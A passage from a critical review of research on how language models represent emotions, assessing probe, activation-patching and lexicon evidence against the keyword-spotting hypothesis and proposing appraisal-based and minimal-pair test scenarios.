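Keeman's causal evidence for two mechanisms comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Copying from keyword-rich texts into vignettes succeeded for all 17 pairs with different emotions, but for only six or seven of the eight pairs with the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the copied activation carries a general signal of emotional importance rather than a particular emotion. However, the paper defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text, so success on all 17 pairs with different emotions would mean that the activation did carry the particular emotion.

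Keido Labs, where Keeman works, lists an ongoing study that finds that detection and categorisation lie in perpendicular directions of the models' activations. This would be weak support on its own, since two random directions in a model's activations are almost perpendicular anyway.

Probes trained on keyword-free text transferred better than probes trained on keyword-rich text in all six models. Keeman argues that keyword-free text gives a purer emotional signal, while the other probes learn to rely partly on keywords. But keyword-rich text is easier to classify, so any probe tested on it has an advantage. One way to adjust for this is to compare each transferred probe with a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test. In the tuned 1B model, the keyword-trained probe then falls short by .124 and the vignette-trained probe by .075, which shrinks the difference between the two directions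 of transfer from .115 to .049. In the four larger models, the difference shrinks from only .015 to .035 before the adjustment to between .004 and .022 after it. The asymmetry is therefore fairly convincing at 1B and slight at 8B and 9B.

### Why the texts can cluster by type when the probes succeed

The geometric results are much weaker than the probe results. Keeman measured clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a text's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap. In four of the six models, the texts clustered more by whether they were keyword-rich or keyword-free than by emotion (.108 to .133 compared with .038 to .044). In the other two, tuned Llama 8B and base Gemma, they clustered slightly more by emotion (about .09 compared with .07).

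All of these scores are close to 0, so neither kind of grouping is distinct. The comparison also puts emotion at a disadvantage, because each text is compared with the closest of seven other emotions but with only one other type of text. A cluster of keyword-rich texts may also reflect their length or first-person style as much as their keywords.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It made Llama 8B's activations cluster more by emotion and Gemma's less.

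A probe can detect a property even when that property has little influence on the clusters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its input by two yes-or-no features, one simple and one complicated. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, but the simple feature accounted for over half the variance in its last internal layer and the complicated one for only about 5 percent. In a plot of the leading principal components, the activations clustered by the simple feature and showed no clear influence of the complicated one.

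The same thing can happen with emotions and types of text. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is +3 for keyword-rich text and −3 for keyword-free text, and the second is +1 for joy and −1 for grief. If there are equally many texts of each of the four combinations, emotion accounts for 10 percent of the variance, and the silhouette score is .84 for type of text and .28 for emotion. Yet a probe that uses the second number identifies the emotion correctly every time.

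Neither result shows that the emotions still form a circumplex when the keywords are removed. A circumplex specifies which emotions are neighbours, but a probe can work as long as the emotions are separable. The probes could do just as well if the eight emotions lay on a ring in a scrambled order, with terror next to ecstasy. Clustering by type of text doesn't rule out a circumplex either, because each type could have its own ring.

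Keeman did not compare the activations' principal components with human ratings of valence and arousal. The eight emotions would be poorly suited to that comparison, since Keeman chose them as peak intensities and they include nothing like calm, boredom or sleepiness. With eight emotions, a correlation with human ratings would have to exceed about .71 to be statistically significant. A more modest check would be to derive eight emotion vectors from each type of text and compare the similarities between vectors in one set with those in the other.

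### How far the results rule out keyword spotting

Keeman says the findings falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis, which holds that the emotion circuits in earlier studies merely detect emotion words. The near-perfect scores on the vignettes aren't enough to falsify it, because Keeman trained those probes on the vignettes, and a probe trained on keyword-rich text could be using different information.

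The transfer results are better evidence. A probe that relied only on words like "furious" would score at chance on text without them, but the keyword-trained probes scored .81 to .94. This rules out the narrow hypothesis, at least for these probes. A broader version remains possible because the keyword-rich texts also describe events, so the probes could have learned to use words like "funeral" or "stolen", which can appear in either type of text.

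The prompt is a further complication. Its two worked examples contain emotion words and the labels "joy" and "sadness", and Keeman found that these labels were among the tokens that received the most attention at the measured position. The examples are the same for every vignette, so a probe can't use them to identify a vignette's emotion. But the activation at that position partly reflects the model's upcoming answer, as with Iyer and colleagues' prompts. Keeman repeated the test without examples in one model, tuned Llama 1B, and got almost the same scores (1.000 for detection and .938 for the eight emotions). The examples are evidently unnecessary in that model, but Keeman presumably still prompted it for an emotion.

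The choice of topics may also have helped the probes. The grief vignettes are about bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Bereavement is an unlikely setting for ecstasy, so the eight emotions apparently did not all share the same topics, whereas the emotions in Claude's stories did. A probe might then recognise grief partly by its topics. Cross-validation would not prevent this if Keeman balanced the folds by emotion but not by topic, as the description suggests, because the training data would typically include at least two bereavement vignettes for each one in the test data. Training on two topics and testing on the third would be stricter.

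Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble each other across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this is weak evidence against an effect. Because each topic had only four vignettes, Keeman estimates that most of the tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Keeman notes that grief had uncorrected p-values below .01 in two models. With no real effect, 48 independent tests would produce at least two such values about 8 percent of the time.

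Keeman also wrote all the vignettes alone, and no panel of readers checked which emotion each one conveys. The probes may have learned Keeman's way of portraying vigilance, which might differ from another writer's.

Two further experiments give evidence on whether the models use more than vocabulary. In one, Keeman disabled the models' layers one at a time. In tuned Llama 1B, 12 of the 16 attention layers each lowered accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20 percent when disabled, but only one did so on keyword-rich text. The small model seems to depend on more of its layers when there are no keywords. However, harder tasks are generally easier to disrupt, and the difference almost disappeared in the larger models.

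In the other experiment, Keeman tested whether the probe was only detecting rich description, using 24 vivid texts with no emotional content, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of tuned Llama 1B, the probe gave these texts an average probability of .04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional. This makes vividness an unlikely explanation, but the texts also lack the objects and events found in the emotional vignettes, such as urns and forged signatures, so the probe could still be detecting words associated with emotional situations.

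At layer 0, the average probability was .32, and it exceeded .5 for some texts. Keeman describes the probe at that layer as effectively a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The embedding table has the same entry for the colon after every text, so "layer 0" presumably means the output of the first layer. The fall from .32 to .04 is some evidence that later layers correct mistakes that come from a purely lexical reading.

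The early ceiling for detection is more ambiguous. Keeman takes it as a sign of a fast, general response to emotional content, but information about individual words should also be easiest to read in the first few layers.

### A larger set and its vocabulary checks

In April 2026 Keeman released *AIPsy-Affect*, a collection of 480 texts that includes the original vignettes. It has four vignettes for each combination of the same eight emotions and six topics, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Each of these 192 vignettes has its own neutral counterpart. The collection also has 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral texts.

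The neutral counterparts keep the characters, objects, setting and approximate length of the originals. In one rage vignette, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the account shows six automatic deposits. The original has 82 words and the counterpart 81. The counterpart is a much closer match for the scene of betrayal than an unrelated text would be.

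The new collection does less to improve statistical power. Keeman had estimated that the topic tests needed about three times as many vignettes, 12 per topic instead of four. *AIPsy-Affect* doubles the number of vignettes by adding topics, so each combination of emotion and topic still has four.

Keeman checked every vignette against a list of emotion words while writing, then ran three audits on the finished collection. One used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is from a fixed list of rated words. VADER scored the vignettes as more negative than their neutral counterparts, but none of the 441 strongly rated words it found in the keyword-free texts names an emotion. The most frequent included "hand", "block" and "clean", while "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. The median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. For example, it was slightly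 positive for grief and clearly negative for amazement. Keeman attributes the difference between the vignettes and their neutral counterparts to the situations described, not to leaked emotion words.

Another audit used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 words to emotions. These words made up 6.0 percent of the vignettes and 7.1 percent of the neutral texts.

The last audit used a small neural network that other researchers had trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. On average, it gave the vignettes a .44 probability of being emotional, compared with .24 for the neutral texts. It identified the right emotion for 82.5 percent of a keyword-rich comparison set but only 5.2 percent of the vignettes, which is worse than guessing. The low score is less surprising given that the network apparently gave "neutral" more than half of the probability on average, and every vignette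 it labeled neutral counted as an error.

### What a word list misses

*AIPsy-Affect* concludes that the emotion in these texts lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. The audits establish that the vignettes don't name their emotions, but they can't establish this wider claim. A lexicon gives preset scores to the words on its list and ignores all others, so it can't detect that withdrawals in these particular texts tend to mean betrayal while deposits mean that all is well.

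A bag-of-words classifier trained on the vignettes could learn that, but Keeman did not report one in either study. The comparison between lexicons and probes is uneven because the probes were trained on the vignettes and the lexicons were not.

The VADER audit gives a hint of what a trained classifier might find. The rank-test statistic reported in *AIPsy-Affect* shows that a vignette scored higher than a neutral text in 11,500.5 of the 192 × 192 = 36,864 pairs, or 31 percent (a tie counts as half). Using lower VADER scores to detect emotional text would therefore give an AUROC of .69. The same calculation gives .73 for the neural network. A fixed word list with no training on the vignettes thus separated them from their neutral counterparts almost as well as a network that reads words in context.

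The remaining words in a text can carry a good deal of information about emotion after the emotion words are removed. For a 2018 competition described in *IEST*, Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) collected tweets with an emotion word followed by "that", "because" or "when", and replaced the emotion word with a placeholder. They trained a simple classifier on about 153,000 of these tweets, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 60 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while random guessing among the six emotions would score about 17 percent. The best system in the competition scored 71 percent.

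People scored only 45 percent on a sample of 900 tweets. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the automatic systems were using subtle regularities in the wording that people don't use. Some cues were more obvious, though few people would call them emotion words. For example, every system correctly classified a tweet containing "hungry" as anger and one containing "underwear" as disgust. The result probably overstates how well a classifier could do on the vignettes, because some tweets still contained a second emotion word and the classifier had far more text to learn from.

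Keido Labs overstates its case in saying that every earlier study of emotion in AI used texts containing the emotion words under test. This competition and the keyword-free scenarios in *Representation Engineering* are counterexamples. Studies of language models' activations use trained lexical baselines less often than keyword-free text. Bollepally and colleagues included such a baseline, but they had 400 descriptions per emotion, compared with 24 vignettes per emotion in *AIPsy-Affect*.

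With so few vignettes, a low score for a bag-of-words classifier would not rule out vocabulary as the explanation for the detection result. Most of the telling words would appear only once or twice, and a classifier trained on "urn" would learn nothing about "coffin". Averaging the words' entries in the model's embedding table, as Hollowell did with Claude's stories, would be a stronger baseline because related words have similar entries. Researchers could train this baseline and the probes on five of the six topics and test them on the sixth. If the baseline also came close to 1.000, vocabulary would be enough to explain the detection result. If it stayed near VADER's .69 while probes on the deeper layers remained near 1.000, the models would have to be using information about how the words combine.

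## Scenarios defined by appraisals or by one changed fact

A system that has learned to associate things with emotions, such as urns with grief, could still do well on Keeman's vignettes. A stricter test keeps the same things in the scene and changes what they mean for the character. Appraisal theory offers a systematic way to make such changes.

### Building a scene from appraisals

An appraisal is a judgement about an event, such as whether it was expected, who caused it and whether it can be undone. Appraisal theories hold that these judgements together help determine which emotion a person feels. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) illustrate this with two sentences that report a death. "The tyrant passed away" suggests relief, while "my dog passed away" suggests sadness.

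To write a vignette from appraisals alone, a researcher chooses a value for each appraisal and then invents events that fit. Suppose the event should be unpleasant, unexpected, impossible to undo and the main character's own fault. One result might be:

> Tom latched the garden gate at eight, and Nadia left it open at nine. That evening Nadia found her rabbit dead in the road.

Most readers would probably expect Nadia to feel guilty. Swapping the names in the first sentence changes only who was responsible:

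> Nadia latched the garden gate at eight, and Tom left it open at nine. That evening Nadia found her rabbit dead in the road.

Now Nadia is more likely to be angry, although the two versions contain exactly the same words. Other appraisals can change in a similar way. If a storm had blown the gate open, nobody would be to blame and Nadia would probably just be sad. If she had found the rabbit unhurt under a hedge, she would be relieved.

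Troiano and colleagues collected ratings from people describing their own experiences, and these ratings support the choice of responsibility for this example. The table gives the average ratings for guilt and anger on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Appraisal | Guilt | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Others' responsibility | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Own control | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Others' control | 2.6 | 4.1 |
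| Suddenness | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Unpleasantness | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Clash with own standards | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The first four rows make up 86 percent of the squared difference between guilt and anger across all 21 of the study's appraisals. The two emotions are almost equally unpleasant, so a valence axis would barely separate them.

Appraisals separate some pairs of emotions less well. Guilt and shame have nearly the same ratings, including 4.1 and 4.0 for own responsibility, so a researcher who wanted a shame vignette would need more than these 21 appraisals.

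### Event descriptions with their emotion words masked

The ratings come from crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 short event descriptions by 2,379 native English speakers. Each writer received the name of one of twelve emotions, or "no particular emotion", and completed a sentence such as "I felt anger when…". The writer then rated how much each of the 21 appraisals applied to the event.

This format reduced the need to mention the emotion again, but writers could still do so. Troiano and colleagues masked emotion words only in the 1,200 descriptions they later showed to other readers. They replaced the name of the emotion, its synonyms and misspelled versions with three dots, so "furious" disappeared from a text about anger. The rules they describe target the emotion in the prompt, so a different emotion word, such as "sad" in a text about anger, might remain. Anyone using the other 5,400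 descriptions to test the vocabulary hypothesis would have to mask them first.

Other clues to the emotion remain after masking. When the first few rounds produced many texts on the same topics, the researchers gave later writers a list of topics to avoid for each emotion, such as death and illness for sadness. The lists differed, so topics still varied between emotions. "Spider" remained among the most frequent nouns for fear, and "award" among those for pride. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka note that emotion datasets typically contain overt cues, and they used appraisal theory to assemble texts that require more inference.

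Five readers judged each masked text. They chose the writer's emotion about half the time, compared with roughly 8 percent for guessing among 13 options. Their appraisal ratings typically differed from the writer's by 1.57 points, while two people answering at random would typically differ by 2. When ratings were averaged for each emotion, readers and writers were always within one point of each other. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to how guilt differs from anger in general, but a poor guide to any one description.

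The writers also started from the name of an emotion, so their ratings may partly reflect what the word means. A vignette that starts from appraisals avoids this problem if readers then choose the emotion themselves.

### Short stories and brain activity

Researchers had already used appraisals to study how the human brain arranges emotions. For *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) wrote 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one, an airline loses a woman's camping gear and refuses to compensate her. In another, a girl hears barking from the garage after years of being told that a puppy would be too much trouble. Readers choosing among the 20 emotions picked the intended one 65 percent of the time.

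Other people rated the stories. Some answered questions about 38 appraisals, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. Others rated how strongly the character felt each of six basic emotions, and the rest rated the character's valence and arousal. A classifier that used only the appraisal ratings chose the right emotion for 57 percent of the stories, significantly more than classifiers that used either of the other two sets of ratings.

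Skerry and Saxe then scanned 22 people's brains while they read the stories. For each brain region, they made a table of how much the activity patterns differed between each pair of emotions, and compared it with tables based on the ratings and on the words in the stories. This is representational similarity analysis, using brain activity instead of a model's activations. The results below are for two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain that respond when people think about other people's thoughts. Each figure is a rank correlation, averaged over 20 people.

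| Basis of the comparison table | Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex | Middle medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 38 appraisals | .08 | .06 |
| Valence and arousal | .06 | .04 |
| Six basic emotions | .05 | .03 |
| How often readers confused the emotions | .04 | .03 |
| Word frequencies | .02 | .02 |
| Separate categories, all equally different | .02 | .01 |

The appraisal table did significantly better than every other table in both regions. The correlations are low partly because any one person's scans are noisy. At the group level, the appraisal correlations were .28 and .21. Having 38 dimensions gave the appraisals no automatic advantage, because the comparison fits nothing to the brain data.

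However, the 38 appraisals include pleasantness and whether the event suited the character's goals, so they capture much of valence. The result is good evidence that valence and arousal don't fully explain the brain data, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant.

The evidence against word statistics is weaker. A table of word frequencies doesn't capture the relation between "airline" and "luggage", and ten short stories per emotion are too little text for reliable counts. Averaged word vectors, like those in Hollowell's embedding-table baseline, might have done considerably better. Even the simple word counts were the best match in a third region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

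### Appraisals inside language models

Language models' activations also contain appraisal information. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, gave crowd-enVENT descriptions to ten models and asked each to name the emotion. They analysed only the descriptions where the model's answer matched the writer's, which left at least 2,700 per model. Most of their appraisal analysis used the smallest Llama model, which has 16 layers.

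Tak and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the emotion and another to predict each appraisal rating. A linear probe's weights form a direction in the model's activations, so they could measure the cosine between, for instance, the direction for anger and the direction for other people's responsibility. The cosines had the expected signs in every layer, but they were largest in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last. They conclude that appraisals provide a foundation for the emotion representations, which separate from them in later layers.

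That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The probes detected appraisals poorly in the early layers, where the cosines were largest, and well near the end, where the cosines vanished. When both kinds of probe perform poorly, they may rely on the same crude clues, such as unpleasant words, which would make their directions similar. A cosine near zero in the last layer doesn't show that the concepts have separated either, since two probes can read related information from different directions.

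The researchers also changed the activations directly. At layer 9, they added the direction for other people's responsibility, after removing its overlap with the other appraisals. The model then answered "anger" more often. Subtracting the direction made it answer "guilt" more often, much as swapping the names does in the story about the rabbit. Similar changes had no effect in late layers, and in early layers the results made no psychological sense.

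This is the most direct evidence so far that a model uses something like appraisals, but it has a plausible alternative explanation. Descriptions of anger have high ratings for others' responsibility and descriptions of guilt have low ones, so a probe trained on both could learn to distinguish anger from guilt without representing responsibility. Adding the probe's direction would then produce anger simply because that direction separates anger from guilt. Training the responsibility probe only on descriptions of anger, where the ratings still vary, would largely remove this problem. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions.

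In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma models and one Llama model as the models read 9,870 descriptions of six emotions, some of them from crowd-enVENT. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. The study did not start from appraisals.

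In all three models, features for grammar and formatting appeared first, then features for topics and situations, and finally features for emotions. Shu and colleagues suggest that probes succeed in the middle layers because they detect situations that go with an emotion, before the model represents the emotion itself. This would fit the high probe scores on Keeman's vignettes. But the prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", so the late emotion features could be part of producing the answer. The labels are also approximate, because other language models wrote many of the feature descriptions and sorted them into the three types.

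For disgust, the features that most influenced the answer had descriptions such as negative sentiment and emotional turmoil, and none was specific to disgust. The smallest model also recognised disgust poorly, scoring .28 out of 1, compared with .79 for joy. When Shu and colleagues learned new strengths for about a hundred features, the score for disgust rose to .68. The feature they strengthened most was described as "power dynamics and social interactions". This sounds a little like an appraisal of who is in control, but they did not test that interpretation.

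Neither study measured the emotion geometry that this literature usually reports. Tak and colleagues compared emotions with appraisals rather than with each other. A later version of Shu and colleagues' paper counts how many features each pair of emotions shares, and finds the most overlap between disgust and anger. These counts form a rough similarity table, but the main analysis does not relate them to appraisals, valence or arousal.

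### Changing one fact

The strictest control on vocabulary is a pair of texts that differ only in one fact, which changes the emotion. When a researcher subtracts one text's activation from the other's, whatever the texts share cancels out, including topic, length, style and nearly all the words.

Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts of this kind in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, reports that the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. Only one of the prompt's 25 words differs, so the word counts of the two versions have a cosine similarity of .96.

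At the digit where the prompts diverge, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, with the largest difference just before Claude's reply. Both the wording and the user's mood are cheerful in the two prompts, so neither explains the vector's activity.

The result partly reflects the reply that Claude was about to write. In a separate test with eight prompts, the vectors' activations just before the reply correlated at .87 with their activations during it. But the "terrified" vector was also more active on the user's words, so the danger had already affected how Claude processed the message.

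A bag of words has difficulty with such pairs because it gives each word a fixed score and adds the scores up. It could separate the two Tylenol prompts by treating "8" as a frightening digit, but that would fail wherever a larger number is safer, as with hours of sleep before a long drive. The tyrant and the dog show why no choice of scores can work. Suppose each either dies or recovers:

| | Dies | Recovers |
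|---|---|---|
| Tyrant | Welcome | Unwelcome |
| Dog | Unwelcome | Welcome |

The scores for the two welcome sentences add up to tyrant + dies + dog + recovers, and the scores for the two unwelcome ones add up to the same total. The welcome sentences therefore can't both score higher than the unwelcome ones, whatever number each word receives. The same applies to a linear probe on averaged embedding-table entries, since averaging also adds up fixed contributions from each word. Only a system in which one word's effect depends on the other can get all four right.

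The story about the rabbit is harder still, because both versions use the same words equally often. Skerry and Saxe give a similar example in discussing the limits of their method: eating a whole cake and then swearing to keep to a diet feels different from doing them in the opposite order. A list of appraisals can also miss this difference, unless one of them captures the order of events.

These pairs are strong evidence against the simple form of the vocabulary hypothesis, but they don't rule out the word-statistics hypothesis. Claude's training text presumably includes warnings in which large doses of Tylenol appear near "overdose" and "emergency". A model could learn from these that the combination of drug and dose is frightening, even if neither is frightening alone. Using an unfamiliar danger, such as an invented drug whose safe dose is given earlier in the prompt, would make that explanation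 less likely.

A response to one changed fact also shows little about the whole geometry. If the change makes "terrified" more active, vectors that point in nearly the same direction, such as "afraid", should usually become more active too. But this doesn't show whether envy is closer to anger or to sadness. In principle, 170 changes linking all 171 emotions in a chain would be enough to place every emotion relative to the others. Researchers could then check for consistency, using different scenes for each step. The change from guilt to anger plus the change from anger to sadness should roughly equal the change from guilt to sadness.

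Many pairs of emotions have no single fact that would turn one into the other. It is hard to think of one that would turn nostalgia into disgust, for example. The choice of facts would also affect the axes. If the scenes mostly varied who was responsible, PC1 would probably be responsibility, just as one contrast between emotions can determine PC1 when it dominates the list. Carefully matched scenes are therefore much more useful for testing the vocabulary hypothesis than the stimulus hypothesis.

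### Dividing the credit

Matched pairs can show that a model uses more than individual words, but not how much of its emotion geometry depends on those words. Researchers could estimate this by predicting how similar each pair of emotions is in the model from three measures together: how similar the vocabulary in their texts is, how similar their rated appraisals are, and whether they belong to the same emotion family.

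Researchers could test predictions drawn from the appraisal table. Across the 21 average ratings from Troiano and colleagues, anger and disgust are 1.7 apart, and fear is 2.8 from each of them. For comparison, guilt and shame are 0.9 apart, and anger and joy are 7.2 apart. If appraisals organise a model's emotions, disgust should be closer to anger than to fear. The overlap that Shu and colleagues found and the clusters of Reddit comments fit this prediction, but Gemma's vectors for 171 emotions do not, because they put "disgusted" in the fear family.

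A table's unique contribution is the drop in the share of variance explained when that table is left out of the prediction. In the following invented example, word overlap and appraisals correlate at .6, and each correlates with categories at .5.

| Table | Variance explained alone | Unique contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 36% | 3% |
| Appraisals | 49% | 14% |
| Categories | 25% | 1% |
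| All three together | 55% | – |

Of the 55 points, 37 are shared and can't be credited to any one table. It would therefore be misleading to report only the first result, 36 percent for word overlap, which makes vocabulary look important, or only the unique contributions, which make it look almost irrelevant. Skerry and Saxe had tables of all these kinds but compared how well each did by itself, so their results don't separate shared from unique contributions.

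The prediction should also include a table for valence and arousal, because appraisals include pleasantness and could otherwise appear to explain an effect of valence alone. If one table is poorly measured, some of its effect will be attributed to the others. With raw word counts, for example, appraisals may appear to explain what a better measure of vocabulary would have explained. Significance tests should shuffle the emotions rather than the pairs, because each emotion appears in many pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

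The three hypotheses also need different tables. The vocabulary hypothesis needs one of word overlap in the test texts, and the word-statistics hypothesis needs one based on vectors such as GloVe, which are learned only from co-occurrence. A large unique contribution from appraisals would then show that simple co-occurrence doesn't capture the relevant patterns in text well, but it would not prove that the model learned appraisals from anything other than those patterns. Only repeating the whole analysis with another list of emotions would show whether each table's contribution depends on the list.

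Claude's stories would be a poor choice of material for this analysis. In Gemma, the embedding-table baseline's agreement with layer 31 was .882. Treated as a correlation, that figure means the baseline alone accounts for .882², or 78 percent, of the variance, so appraisals could add at most 22 points, even if the model relied on them heavily. The analysis would need texts in which vocabulary and appraisals vary separately. Scenes like the two about the rabbit would provide emotions that share words but differ in appraisals. Emotions that share appraisals but differ in words could come from stories with the same pattern of blame and surprise, set in a kitchen, an airport and a law firm.
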